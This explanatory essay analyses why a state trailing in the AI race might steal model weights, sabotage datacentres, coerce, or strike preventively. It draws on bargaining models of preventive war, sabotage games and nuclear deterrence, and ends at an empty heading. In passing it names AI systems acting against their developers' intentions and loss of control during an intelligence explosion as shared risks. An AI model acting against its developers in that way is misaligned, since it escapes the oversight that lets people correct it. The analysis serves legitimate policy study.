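# Why a state that is behind in AI might turn to espionage, sabotage or force against the leader

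## The AI race, the state that is behind, and the moves open to it

The AI race is the competition among companies, and increasingly among governments, to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Many competitors aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a broad range of important tasks. Some aim for superintelligence, which would far exceed people in nearly all intellectual tasks. The leading state is the one whose developers have the most capable systems, and a lagging state is a rival whose developers trail them. In late 2026 the United States leads and China is second. Most strategists use these two as their example, though little of the reasoning depends on which country is in which position. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney notes that the two could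 swap roles, or that Russia could replace China in the example. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason to attack a rival's AI projects because it cannot otherwise compete.

States usually accept being second in a technology. AI may be different because AI systems could come to do most of the work of designing their successors, so a small lead might grow quickly, perhaps into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could stop its holder from getting its way. A government that is behind and expects this has a reason to act early, whether by stealing from the leader or by trying to slow it through hidden damage, threats or open attack. Speaking of "states" is a simplification. Private companies make many of the key decisions in American AI, as Delaney observes, so the victim of a theft or an attack would often be a company, while the response would probably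 come from a government.

### What frontier AI depends on

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. To train one, a developer processes a vast amount of text and other data on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system. Developers also need chips to run the trained model, whether as one copy or many at once. They house the chips in very large datacentres, which use a great deal of electricity. They also need skilled people who know which experiments are worth running.

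A rival can copy some of these inputs, but it can only build others for itself or destroy them. Model weights, source code and research notes are files that a rival can copy while the owner keeps the originals, and whoever copies the weights has the model. A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Chinese developers use distillation partly to offset American limits on chip sales, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

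Chips, power plants and datacentres cannot be stolen over a network, so a lagging state has to buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the strategic weight of AI chips to that of uranium in the nuclear age, and points to Taiwan, the centre of AI chip production, as a place where rising tension could have wide consequences. An attacker can, however, wreck a datacentre or cut its power. Skilled people are harder to classify as targets for theft or sabotage, because they change employers and take what they know with them. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) lists a large pool of AI engineers among China's strengths.

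A lagging state can gain only so much from any one move. If it steals model weights, how much it can use them depends on how many chips it has. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend both on how capable a country's AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. Delaney raises the possibility that China could have the same models as the United States and still fail to compete because it lacks computing power. Destroying a large datacentre could set the leader back, but it would not improve the lagging state's own models.

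### How far behind China is

China's best models were about six months behind American ones in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. On July 8, it finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had released on June 16. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. A CAISI test in April had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Both results are close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI, a research group, found between 2023 and the end of 2025, when the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

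Other sources make the gap look smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. These figures can be consistent with the estimates in months, because half a year of progress may amount to only a few points if all the leading models score near the top of a test. The *AI Index Report* also warns that AI is outpacing the tests meant to measure it.

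The choice of test matters as well. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published 35 benchmark results for its new model, Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 30 on which it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but only 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed that it was six months behind, and at least four. Mowshowitz also remarked that the months are "denser now", because AI is moving faster and a six-month lag represents more progress than it used to.

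The lag also differs by skill. In hacking, the British government's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, where UK AISI (2026) had found six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, went further in November, saying that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Its main example was an American developer's report in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That suggests a lag of about five months, which is close to six. Unlike this one, most such comparisons cover models that developers have released to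 the public. A lagging state with good intelligence might compare itself with the models that American laboratories keep back, and find itself further behind.

Late in the year there were signs that the gap might widen. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said new chip restrictions could push the launch into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested the lag could reach nine months.

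The gap in computing power is separate from the gap in months. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The remaining 29 percent includes China's share as well as those of Europe, the Gulf states and all other American owners. On these figures, the five companies had at least 2.4 times as much computing power as China, and probably a good deal more, although Epoch's data do not cover every chip.

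Chinese developers have also used advanced American chips without owning them, by renting them in datacentres outside China. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to restrict that access by requiring licences. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects that losing all its overseas computing power would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. A chip shortage can therefore put even a skilled developer's models further behind.

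### Four moves against the leader

The hostile moves open to a lagging state differ in what it hopes to achieve and in whether it wants to be seen.

| Move | Aim | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | A gain for oneself: copies of weights, code or plans, or knowledge of the rival's progress | Hidden, ideally for good |
| Covert sabotage | A loss for the rival: delay, damage, or doubt about its own systems | The damage may show, but the author stays hidden |
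| Coercion | A change in the rival's behaviour, brought about by a threat | Open, at least to the rival's government |
| Armed attack | Destruction of the rival's capacity by force | Open, and hard to deny |

A lagging state can use espionage to monitor the leader's progress as well as to copy its work. Monitoring alone doesn't improve the state's own models, but it can show whether there is cause for alarm, which may determine whether the state takes further action. Sabotage improves the lagging state's position only relative to its rival, and may even slow the saboteur's own developers if they have been learning from the leader's models. Coercion requires the leader to know about the threat, and it succeeds best when the threatening state never has to carry it out. The threatened harm could be sabotage, a missile strike, or something unrelated to AI, such as a trade embargo. Hendrycks and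 colleagues propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

Delaney ranks the destructive moves from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs and datacentres, untraceable sabotage, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks the moves become much less likely as they become more severe. The list contains only ways of slowing the leader, so it omits espionage.

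However, an explosion that hired criminals set off inside a datacentre might do as much damage as a missile, so severity alone does not separate sabotage from armed attack. The practical difference is whether the victim can establish who did it. Karl Mueller writes in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a large strike with missiles or bombs would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay covert. A threat to punish the attacker is much weaker if nobody can identify them.

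### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The rival may have no plan to attack anyone, and the attacker acts on a forecast of what it could do with more strength. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes the rival is about to strike and hits first to avoid taking the first blow.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall two preventive proposals from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, suggested nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Most imaginable attacks on AI projects would also be preventive, because a training run is not an attack on anyone. Writers do not always distinguish "preventive" from "pre-emptive". Delaney, for example, uses "pre-emptive" for attacks meant to keep a rival from gaining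 a large lead.

The line between preventive and preemptive strikes blurs if a government believes that a rival's AI will soon be able to disable its nuclear forces. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that such a government may feel an overwhelming need to strike first. Mueller adds that the belief can be enough, even if the feared disarming strike is technically impossible. A strike on the rival's datacentres would be preventive by the definition above, because no attack is under way, but the officials ordering it might sincerely call it preemptive.

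### A hard case: the copied files and the way back in

Suppose an intruder copies files from a datacentre and leaves a hidden way back in. The copying is espionage, since the intruder gains something and the owner still has the files. The hidden access is harder to classify, because the intruder could use it to steal again or to ruin a training run a year later, and the intruder's superiors may not have decided which.

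Under the definitions above, the operation is espionage until someone uses the access to do damage, when it also becomes sabotage. If the intruder's government instead tells the victim's government about the access and attaches a demand, the access becomes a means of coercion. The classification therefore depends on intentions, which the victim cannot observe directly. Classifying by technique would work even less well, because all three use the same technique. The intruder's choice of files is a partial clue. Copied weights suggest theft, but plans of the cooling and power systems are of little use to someone who only wants the model.

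Even clear signs that a state is preparing a cyberattack would not show whether it intends to carry one out. Hendrycks and colleagues list preparing cyberattacks on AI datacentres among the technical tasks of deterrence, so a government could set up access to a datacentre's systems as a precaution and hope never to use it. The company that finds this access has to decide how to respond without knowing what the government intends.

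### Making none of these moves

A lagging state can also build up its own industry instead of attacking the leader. According to the German broadcaster DW (2026), Chinese firms facing limits on high-end chips have concentrated on dozens of open-source models built on "good enough" technology. The House Homeland Security Committee regards this as a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. Even if the committee is right, China would be pursuing that goal by seeking customers, which doesn't require attacking datacentres.

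A lagging state can also buy chips or rent time on them abroad, for as long as the leader permits it. Another option is to negotiate. Delaney reasons that a China worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. The two governments do talk at the highest level. When the Associated Press published *As the world debates the risks of AI* in September 2026, Xi Jinping was expected to visit Washington.

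The lagging state can also accept second place, perhaps deliberately, as a fast follower that lets a rival do the expensive early work and then copies and applies the results. The appeal of this option depends on the gap staying small. Delaney thinks China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's, and in that case it would have little reason to attack.

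## How expected decline can make a state act early

A government that expects its position to worsen may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Levy calls this reasoning "better now than later" in *Preventive War*. A state that is behind in AI would be in this position if it expected the leader's advantage to grow. Political scientists developed the theory of preventive war to explain conflicts over matters such as territory, railways and nuclear programmes, before anyone applied it to AI.

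### Why rational states fight

Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, on which much of the later work builds, starts from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth. Two governments that agree on who would probably win could therefore divide the disputed prize to match the odds, and both would be better off than if they had fought. Fearon finds two reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach such a bargain.

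One reason rival states can fail to reach a settlement is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has good reason to hide or exaggerate. On the eve of war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not explain why it rated its chances that high without revealing how it planned to win.

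The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot commit now to keeping it. Preventive war is an example, and it can happen even if both governments understand each other perfectly. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both explanations to superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem.

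### A two-period example

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a decline has to be. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on. The lagging state would win a war today with probability p, but from the next period onwards its chance falls to p′. It fights now if

p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d · max(0, p′/(1 − d) − c)

The left side is the value to the lagging state of going to war today. The discount factor, d, measures how much a benefit next period counts compared with the same benefit now. If d is 0.9, an endless stream of 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The lagging state wins that stream with probability p and bears the cost of war, c, whether it wins or loses.

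The right side is the value of waiting for the lagging state, on the best terms the leading state could offer. The 1 is the whole stake for the present period, which the lagging state receives. After that, the leading state is stronger, and the lagging state receives only what it could get by fighting at its new odds, p′/(1 − d) − c. If that amount is negative, the lagging state has no believable threat and gets nothing, which is why the formula includes a zero.

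If d is 0.9 and p is 0.5, war now is worth 5 − c. If the state's chance of winning will fall only to 0.45, war now is never justified, whatever the value of c. As long as the state could still credibly threaten war later, waiting is worth 5.05 − 0.9c, which is always more than 5 − c. If c is too high for that threat to be credible, war now is worth less than the 1 that the state can get immediately by waiting. If the chance of winning will instead fall to 0.1 and c is at least 1, waiting brings 1 now and nothing afterwards, so war now is better whenever c is below 4.

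However, the tipping point is much closer to 0.45 than to 0.1. With c at 3, a fall to 0.41 is enough to make the state prefer war, because war is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1.99. A drop of nine percentage points can be enough because the war does its damage once, while the loss of power reduces what the state gets in every later period.

Powell (2006) criticizes another of Fearon's models for counting the costs of war this way, as a one-time loss. If states are patient, that loss becomes trivial beside an endless stream of benefits. Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction k of the stake. Very patient states then fight if the fall in the chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − k), is greater than k. If war destroyed a fifth of the stake, the fall would have to exceed 25 percentage points to justify fighting. If war destroyed half, no fall would be large enough. Powell's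 version seems more realistic for two large powers whose war could ruin both, and it makes preventive war much harder to justify.

### Why promises cannot buy peace

A war would also hurt the leading state, so it has a reason to offer the lagging state concessions to prevent one. Suppose the stake is worth 10 in total, including 1 this period. The lagging state's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and a war would reduce its payoff by 2, so fighting now is worth 3 to it. The leading state can give up the whole stake this period, and could provide the remaining 2 by promising about 22 percent of the stake in every later period. It would keep 7, whereas a war would bring it 5 at most.

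Both states would prefer this deal to war, but the leading state has no reason to honour it once power has shifted. By then a war would be worth −1 to the lagging state, so it could not enforce the payments by threatening one. Its government foresees this, so it fights before power shifts. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side has received as much as it could secure by force.

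A rising state that means well may still be unable to reassure a declining one. As Fearon explains, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects its rival to invade. German leaders before 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, at the expense of their Austrian ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Similarly, a state leading in AI might sincerely intend to share the benefits of superintelligence but be unable to show that a later government would do so.

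The lagging state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, it would keep its bargaining power and would not need to fight now. Fearon also suggests that the rising state might be able to prevent war by handing over or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains.

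Fearon's model assumes that the lagging state knows exactly what its rival wants. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) drops that assumption. In its game, the leading state first signals how it would use a decisive strategic advantage. The lagging state then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it doesn't, the leading state chooses whether to exploit its advantage. Credible signals of restraint could reduce the risk of preventive conflict here, because the lagging state's fear comes partly from not knowing what kind of rival it faces. They would help less with Fearon's problem, in which even a rival with ordinary motives has a reason to go back on the deal.

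### What the argument needs to be true

For preventive war to make sense, the shift in power has to be large, fast, lasting, foreseen and stoppable. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a laboratory bargaining game in which such wars were less common when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could commit to an offer. That fits the model, although a game played by volunteers for modest stakes is limited evidence about governments. Whether a shift counts as large may also depend on what the new power makes possible. Levy thinks limited shifts are most likely to provoke an attack if they carry the rival across an important military threshold, and gives Israel's strikes on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 as examples. A modest improvement in AI might therefore cause more alarm than its size suggests if it gave the leader some decisive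 new ability.

A slow decline is less likely to lead to war because the two states have time to adjust the bargain. In the example above, a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in one step could justify war. The same fall spread over eight periods, 0.05 at a time, never does, because at each step the leading state can offer enough to cover the next small loss. A period is roughly the time two governments need to renegotiate. If automated AI research did years of work in months, a shift that was once slow enough to negotiate over might happen within a single period.

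Slow rivalry can still lead to war if keeping up is expensive enough. Powell shows that a state may attack when deterring its rival year after year would cost more than fighting. In a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might eventually drive the United States to war. A lagging state that expected to spend heavily on AI forever just to avoid falling further behind might reason similarly.

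In the model, the loss of power is also permanent. If the lagging state's chance of winning in the worked example fell to 0.1 for one period and then returned to 0.5, waiting would always be better than war, provided that the leading state did not attack during that period. Britain expected Germany's gain in relative power in the mid-1930s to be temporary, and Levy regards that expectation as the critical factor behind appeasement. Likewise, Beijing has little reason to fight if it expects to keep reaching each new level of AI capability about half a year after the Americans and thinks it can get through the interval safely. But if it expects whichever state first reaches some threshold to keep its lead permanently, it has reason to fear even a short lag.

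A government must at least suspect a coming shift in power to launch a preventive attack, but the suspicion doesn't need to be strong. Suppose the lagging state is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.5. If war costs 2, the state should attack when it puts the probability of the fall above 26 percent, and if war costs 3, the threshold rises to 44 percent. A state following this rule would sometimes go to war over a shift that was never going to happen.

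Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain where such suspicion might come from. Most large, rapid shifts in power, they argue, result from deliberate military investment. They show that peace prevails if rivals can observe that investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters a state from making it. If a state can hide the investment, it may hope to finish before its rival finds out, and a rival that knows this may strike without conclusive evidence. The AI race fits this account only in part. Datacentres are hard to hide, but companies keep some of their strongest models private, and a breakthrough in automated research might leave little for outsiders to see. Much of the investment is also commercial, so the threat of war is unlikely to deter it as the theory describes.

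Finally, the attack has to have a lasting effect. In the model, the winner secures the stake for good, but bombing datacentres might only delay the leader. Levy notes that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make a related objection to the theory as a whole in *The Armed Peace*, arguing that it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused the war. This objection seems especially serious for AI, because a leader that still had its researchers and copies of its model weights after an attack could resume its rise and would have a new reason to hurry.

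### Why covert action can pass a test that war fails

A state that expects to decline can try covert action instead of going to war or accepting the decline. Levy lists it among the other ways to forestall decline, and it can be worthwhile even if war would do the state far more harm than good. Suppose that a lagging state now receives half the stake, worth 0.5 per period, and expects to lose all of it next period. Sabotage that delayed this by one period would be worth 0.45 after discounting, or about 0.23 if it had an even chance of working. Suppose also that the operation uses resources worth 0.05 and that exposure would bring retaliation that does harm worth 2. Sabotage is then worth trying if the chance of exposure is one in 20, which makes the total expected loss 0.15, but not if the chance is one in five, which makes it 0.45.

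Covert action can therefore be worthwhile in response to a smaller shift in power than would justify open force, or to a shift that is temporary or only suspected. It doesn't have to end the leader's rise, because even a delay may justify a limited operation. But whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the risk of exposure, which officials planning an operation may underestimate.

Researchers disagree about whether low-level operations that slow a rival's growth make war less likely. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, calls these operations "hassling". In Schram's model, the rising state does not know how good its rival is at hassling, so it cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking either hassling or war. Better hassling abilities can then produce worse outcomes, partly because of how the rising state responds. *Hassling as Money Burning* describes how hassling can instead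 discourage war. If low-level conflict would continue even after a major war, the victor would gain less, which makes the major war less attractive. This suggests that sabotage might sometimes replace an attack in the AI race, but the result in *When Deterrence Fails* is a reason not to rely on this.

### Root's games of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written by Philip Root for the research organisation RAND (2026), models the race between the United States and China as a contest in which each country can sabotage the other. Root begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium, where neither country gains by changing its choice alone,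 is mutual sabotage.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play, and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repetition is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can usually punish each other for cheating. In the experiments by Abbink and colleagues, repeated interaction made preventive war less likely. Fearon's example of two gunslingers may explain the difference. If they agree to leave each other alone and one shoots the other in the back, the victim cannot retaliate in the next round. Repetition may likewise do little to restrain two states that each think the first to reach AGI could eliminate the other as a competitor.

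Root's last version includes dangers that threaten both countries and accumulate over time, such as misuse of AI, systems that act against their developers' intentions, and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These risks could create conditions for cooperation, depending on how they enter the payoffs. The example below illustrates this with hypothetical numbers that are not Root's. They give one state's payoff, and the game is the same for its rival.

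| Shared risk | Neither sabotages | Only this state does | Only the rival does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A loss of 2 if anyone sabotages | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| A loss of 2 for each state that sabotages | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |

Without shared risk, sabotage is always the better choice, because a state gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival sabotages. In the second and third rows, each state loses 2 from the first act of sabotage. A second act adds nothing to that loss in the second row, so a state does best by doing whatever it expects its rival to do. In the third row a second act makes the loss larger, so a state should hold back whatever its rival does, because its restraint still reduces the danger even after the rival has sabotaged.

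*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) models the race to AGI and finds that the expected loss from a catastrophe has no effect on the point at which a state decides to race. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the destruction that war would bring. Suppose a first strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy, and launching it means a loss of 1 either way. If the possible destruction is 10, the prize must be worth at least 12, and if it is 100, the prize must be worth at least 102. In the paper's model of the AGI race, a state that waits faces the same danger because its rival goes ahead anyway, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing.

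Others start from similar dangers and reach the opposite conclusion. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, which resembles the second row of the table. They argue that a state convinced of superintelligence's military importance should also expect the race to raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. If trust were the only obstacle, agreement should be fairly easy. Fearon thinks it farfetched that two states would fail to coordinate on an outcome both preferred if coordination were their only problem. Washington and Beijing have no firm agreement, which may mean that their governments see the payoffs differently from Katzke and Futerman, or that neither could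 verify what the other was doing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leaves the payoffs open and calculates the levels of cost at which pausing or racing would serve a state's interest. That seems the better way to use these games, because no race to AGI has ever finished and the payoffs are assumptions. Root's first result shows that mutual sabotage is stable if a government thinks it gains by sabotaging a restrained rival and loses by being the only one to hold back. An equilibrium calculation cannot establish whether governments do think this.

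### Acting from desperation: Japan in 1941

In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, which had a far larger economy. Weaker states rarely wage preventive war on stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, because they are unlikely to win, and Levy names Japan as an important exception. The case is useful for thinking about AI because a lagging state may also be the weaker side from the start.

Levy writes that Japan was most troubled by its shortage of resources and its inability to keep up with American economic power. In a companion commentary, Dale Copeland argues that Japanese leaders expected decline partly because restrictive trade policies left over from the Depression threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed. War seemed to them the lesser of two evils. Fearon mentions a common explanation that they also misjudged American willingness to fight a long war over the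 South Pacific.

The two-period model can show why a weak state might take such a gamble. If Japan had a 20 percent chance of winning now and none later, war was worth 2 − c, where c is the cost of war. If waiting had given Japan the whole stake for one more period, war would have made sense only at a cost below 1. But the United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer and was not offering terms that generous. If another period of peace was worth only 0.1, war made sense at any cost below 1.9. A leading state can therefore make a desperate attack more likely by making peace less valuable to its rival, even if the rival's military prospects stay the same.

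Psychology may also make a declining state more likely to act early. Levy cites evidence that people take greater risks when they face losses, and that political leaders take excessive risks to keep what they have, whereas the model assumes that states weigh gains and losses equally. A government that saw AI as its last chance to remain a great power might accept odds it would otherwise refuse.

Like the oil embargo on Japan, American limits on chip sales deny a rival something it needs to compete, but the comparison is weak in other ways. Japanese planners could estimate when their oil would run out, whereas nobody can calculate when, or whether, an AI lead will become permanent. Japan also hoped to capture oil fields in Southeast Asia, but China would gain no chips by attacking American datacentres, and a war over Taiwan could wreck the factories that make them.

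China also has alternatives that Japan lacked. It can build up its own chip industry, and it can learn from the leader's models by distillation or steal their weights, whereas Japan could not have got the oil it needed by spying. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, which neither Japan nor the United States had in 1941. These weapons limit both what China has to fear from American AI and what it could gain by attacking. China's position would look as bleak as Japan's did only if its government believed that AI could overcome its nuclear deterrent. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

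## Whether the lagging state would expect to be dominated

In the bargaining model, a modest expected loss can justify covert sabotage. A government would probably risk war with a nuclear power only if it believed that losing the AI race meant losing its independence. For China, Delaney takes this to mean either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of the country's standing as a great power. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls it "trampling" when a leading state uses a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival.

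Some writers set a higher bar for such an advantage than others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Delaney distinguishes being able to win from being able to win without heavy losses. The United States might be certain to prevail over China and still leave it alone, because a few surviving Chinese missiles could destroy American cities.

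### From automated research to domination

The fear is that when AI systems take over AI research, the leader's small lead will grow into a large one. The leader would then use its superior AI to develop weapons faster than anyone else. Eventually it could disarm its rivals or shield itself from their nuclear missiles, and they would have to accept its terms.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call the first stage an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, unlike today's AI-assisted research. They write that, by most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. In passages collected in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents.

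A lead of months could matter so much because automation could greatly speed up research. Suppose that it makes research ten times faster, and that the lagging state automates its research six months after the leader. In those six months the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace, so the lagging state is much further behind than a six-month lag would once have left it. The gap then grows if research keeps accelerating, and shrinks if further progress gets harder.

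AI already does a good deal of AI engineering. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the role of coding agents, which write and test software, as crucial. They think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle have arguably begun. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade. Miles Brundage, in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

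However, the work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research would go at most ten times faster. Experiments also take time on scarce chips. The crucial role of coding agents is therefore good evidence that AI assists research, but the sequence the lagging state fears requires something much closer to full automation.

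To dominate, a leader would also need a wide lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe progress as a series of numbered levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They give several reasons to doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, and rivals can steal models or sabotage projects. The leader might also lose control of its own systems during an intelligence explosion, in which case no state would hold the advantage. Military strength also depends partly on numbers. A leader with brilliant designs would still have to manufacture drones and other weapons in bulk, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

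### Fearon's nuclear objection

James Fearon, whose 1995 article supplies the bargaining model, doubts that any lead in AI would let one nuclear power dominate another. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence. He accepts that AI could bring rapid economic growth and better conventional weapons, but denies that it would stop a nuclear-armed state from destroying some of an attacker's cities.

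Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before the nuclear age, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has not been able to make it give them up.

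Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, and it may accept more than a stronger rival would if its survival is at stake and the rival's is not. A leader in AI could therefore have a stronger army and economy and still be unable to dictate terms on matters its rival considered vital.

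To escape this, the leader would need either a strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If the attacker had to hit 100 targets, with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 37 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance against each target, it would still have about one chance in ten of missing at least one. Fearon's objection goes further, because without realistic tests the leader could not know which success rate to expect.

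The leader might instead use AI to disable its rival's command systems. A state that feared this could isolate those systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protect its remaining radio links with strong encryption and codes printed on paper. Any damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the systems recovered.

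The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can hide its forces among decoys, or choose routes by a physical random process such as tossing a coin, which even a superintelligence would lack the information to predict. If AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could move them to lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Better missile defences would encourage states to switch to other means of delivery, such as missiles that manoeuvre unpredictably or undersea drones. Fearon thinks Russian worries about American missile defence have already contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

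Fearon still sees some danger. AI might improve the odds of a first strike against current nuclear forces, and in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Restoring deterrence could mean a costly arms race. The argument also applies only to states whose nuclear forces can survive an attack, so it gives little reassurance to a lagging state without nuclear weapons. Even a nuclear power might lose territory that it did not consider vital.

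How quickly the defender can respond may matter more than Fearon allows. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If automated research produced superintelligence within months, new submarines would come too late. Decoys and better-isolated command systems would probably take less time. The leader would face delays too, since it would have to build and deploy whatever its AI designed. Constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, according to the same paper, though it might invite a destabilising arms race.

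### The answer from Hendrycks and Khoja

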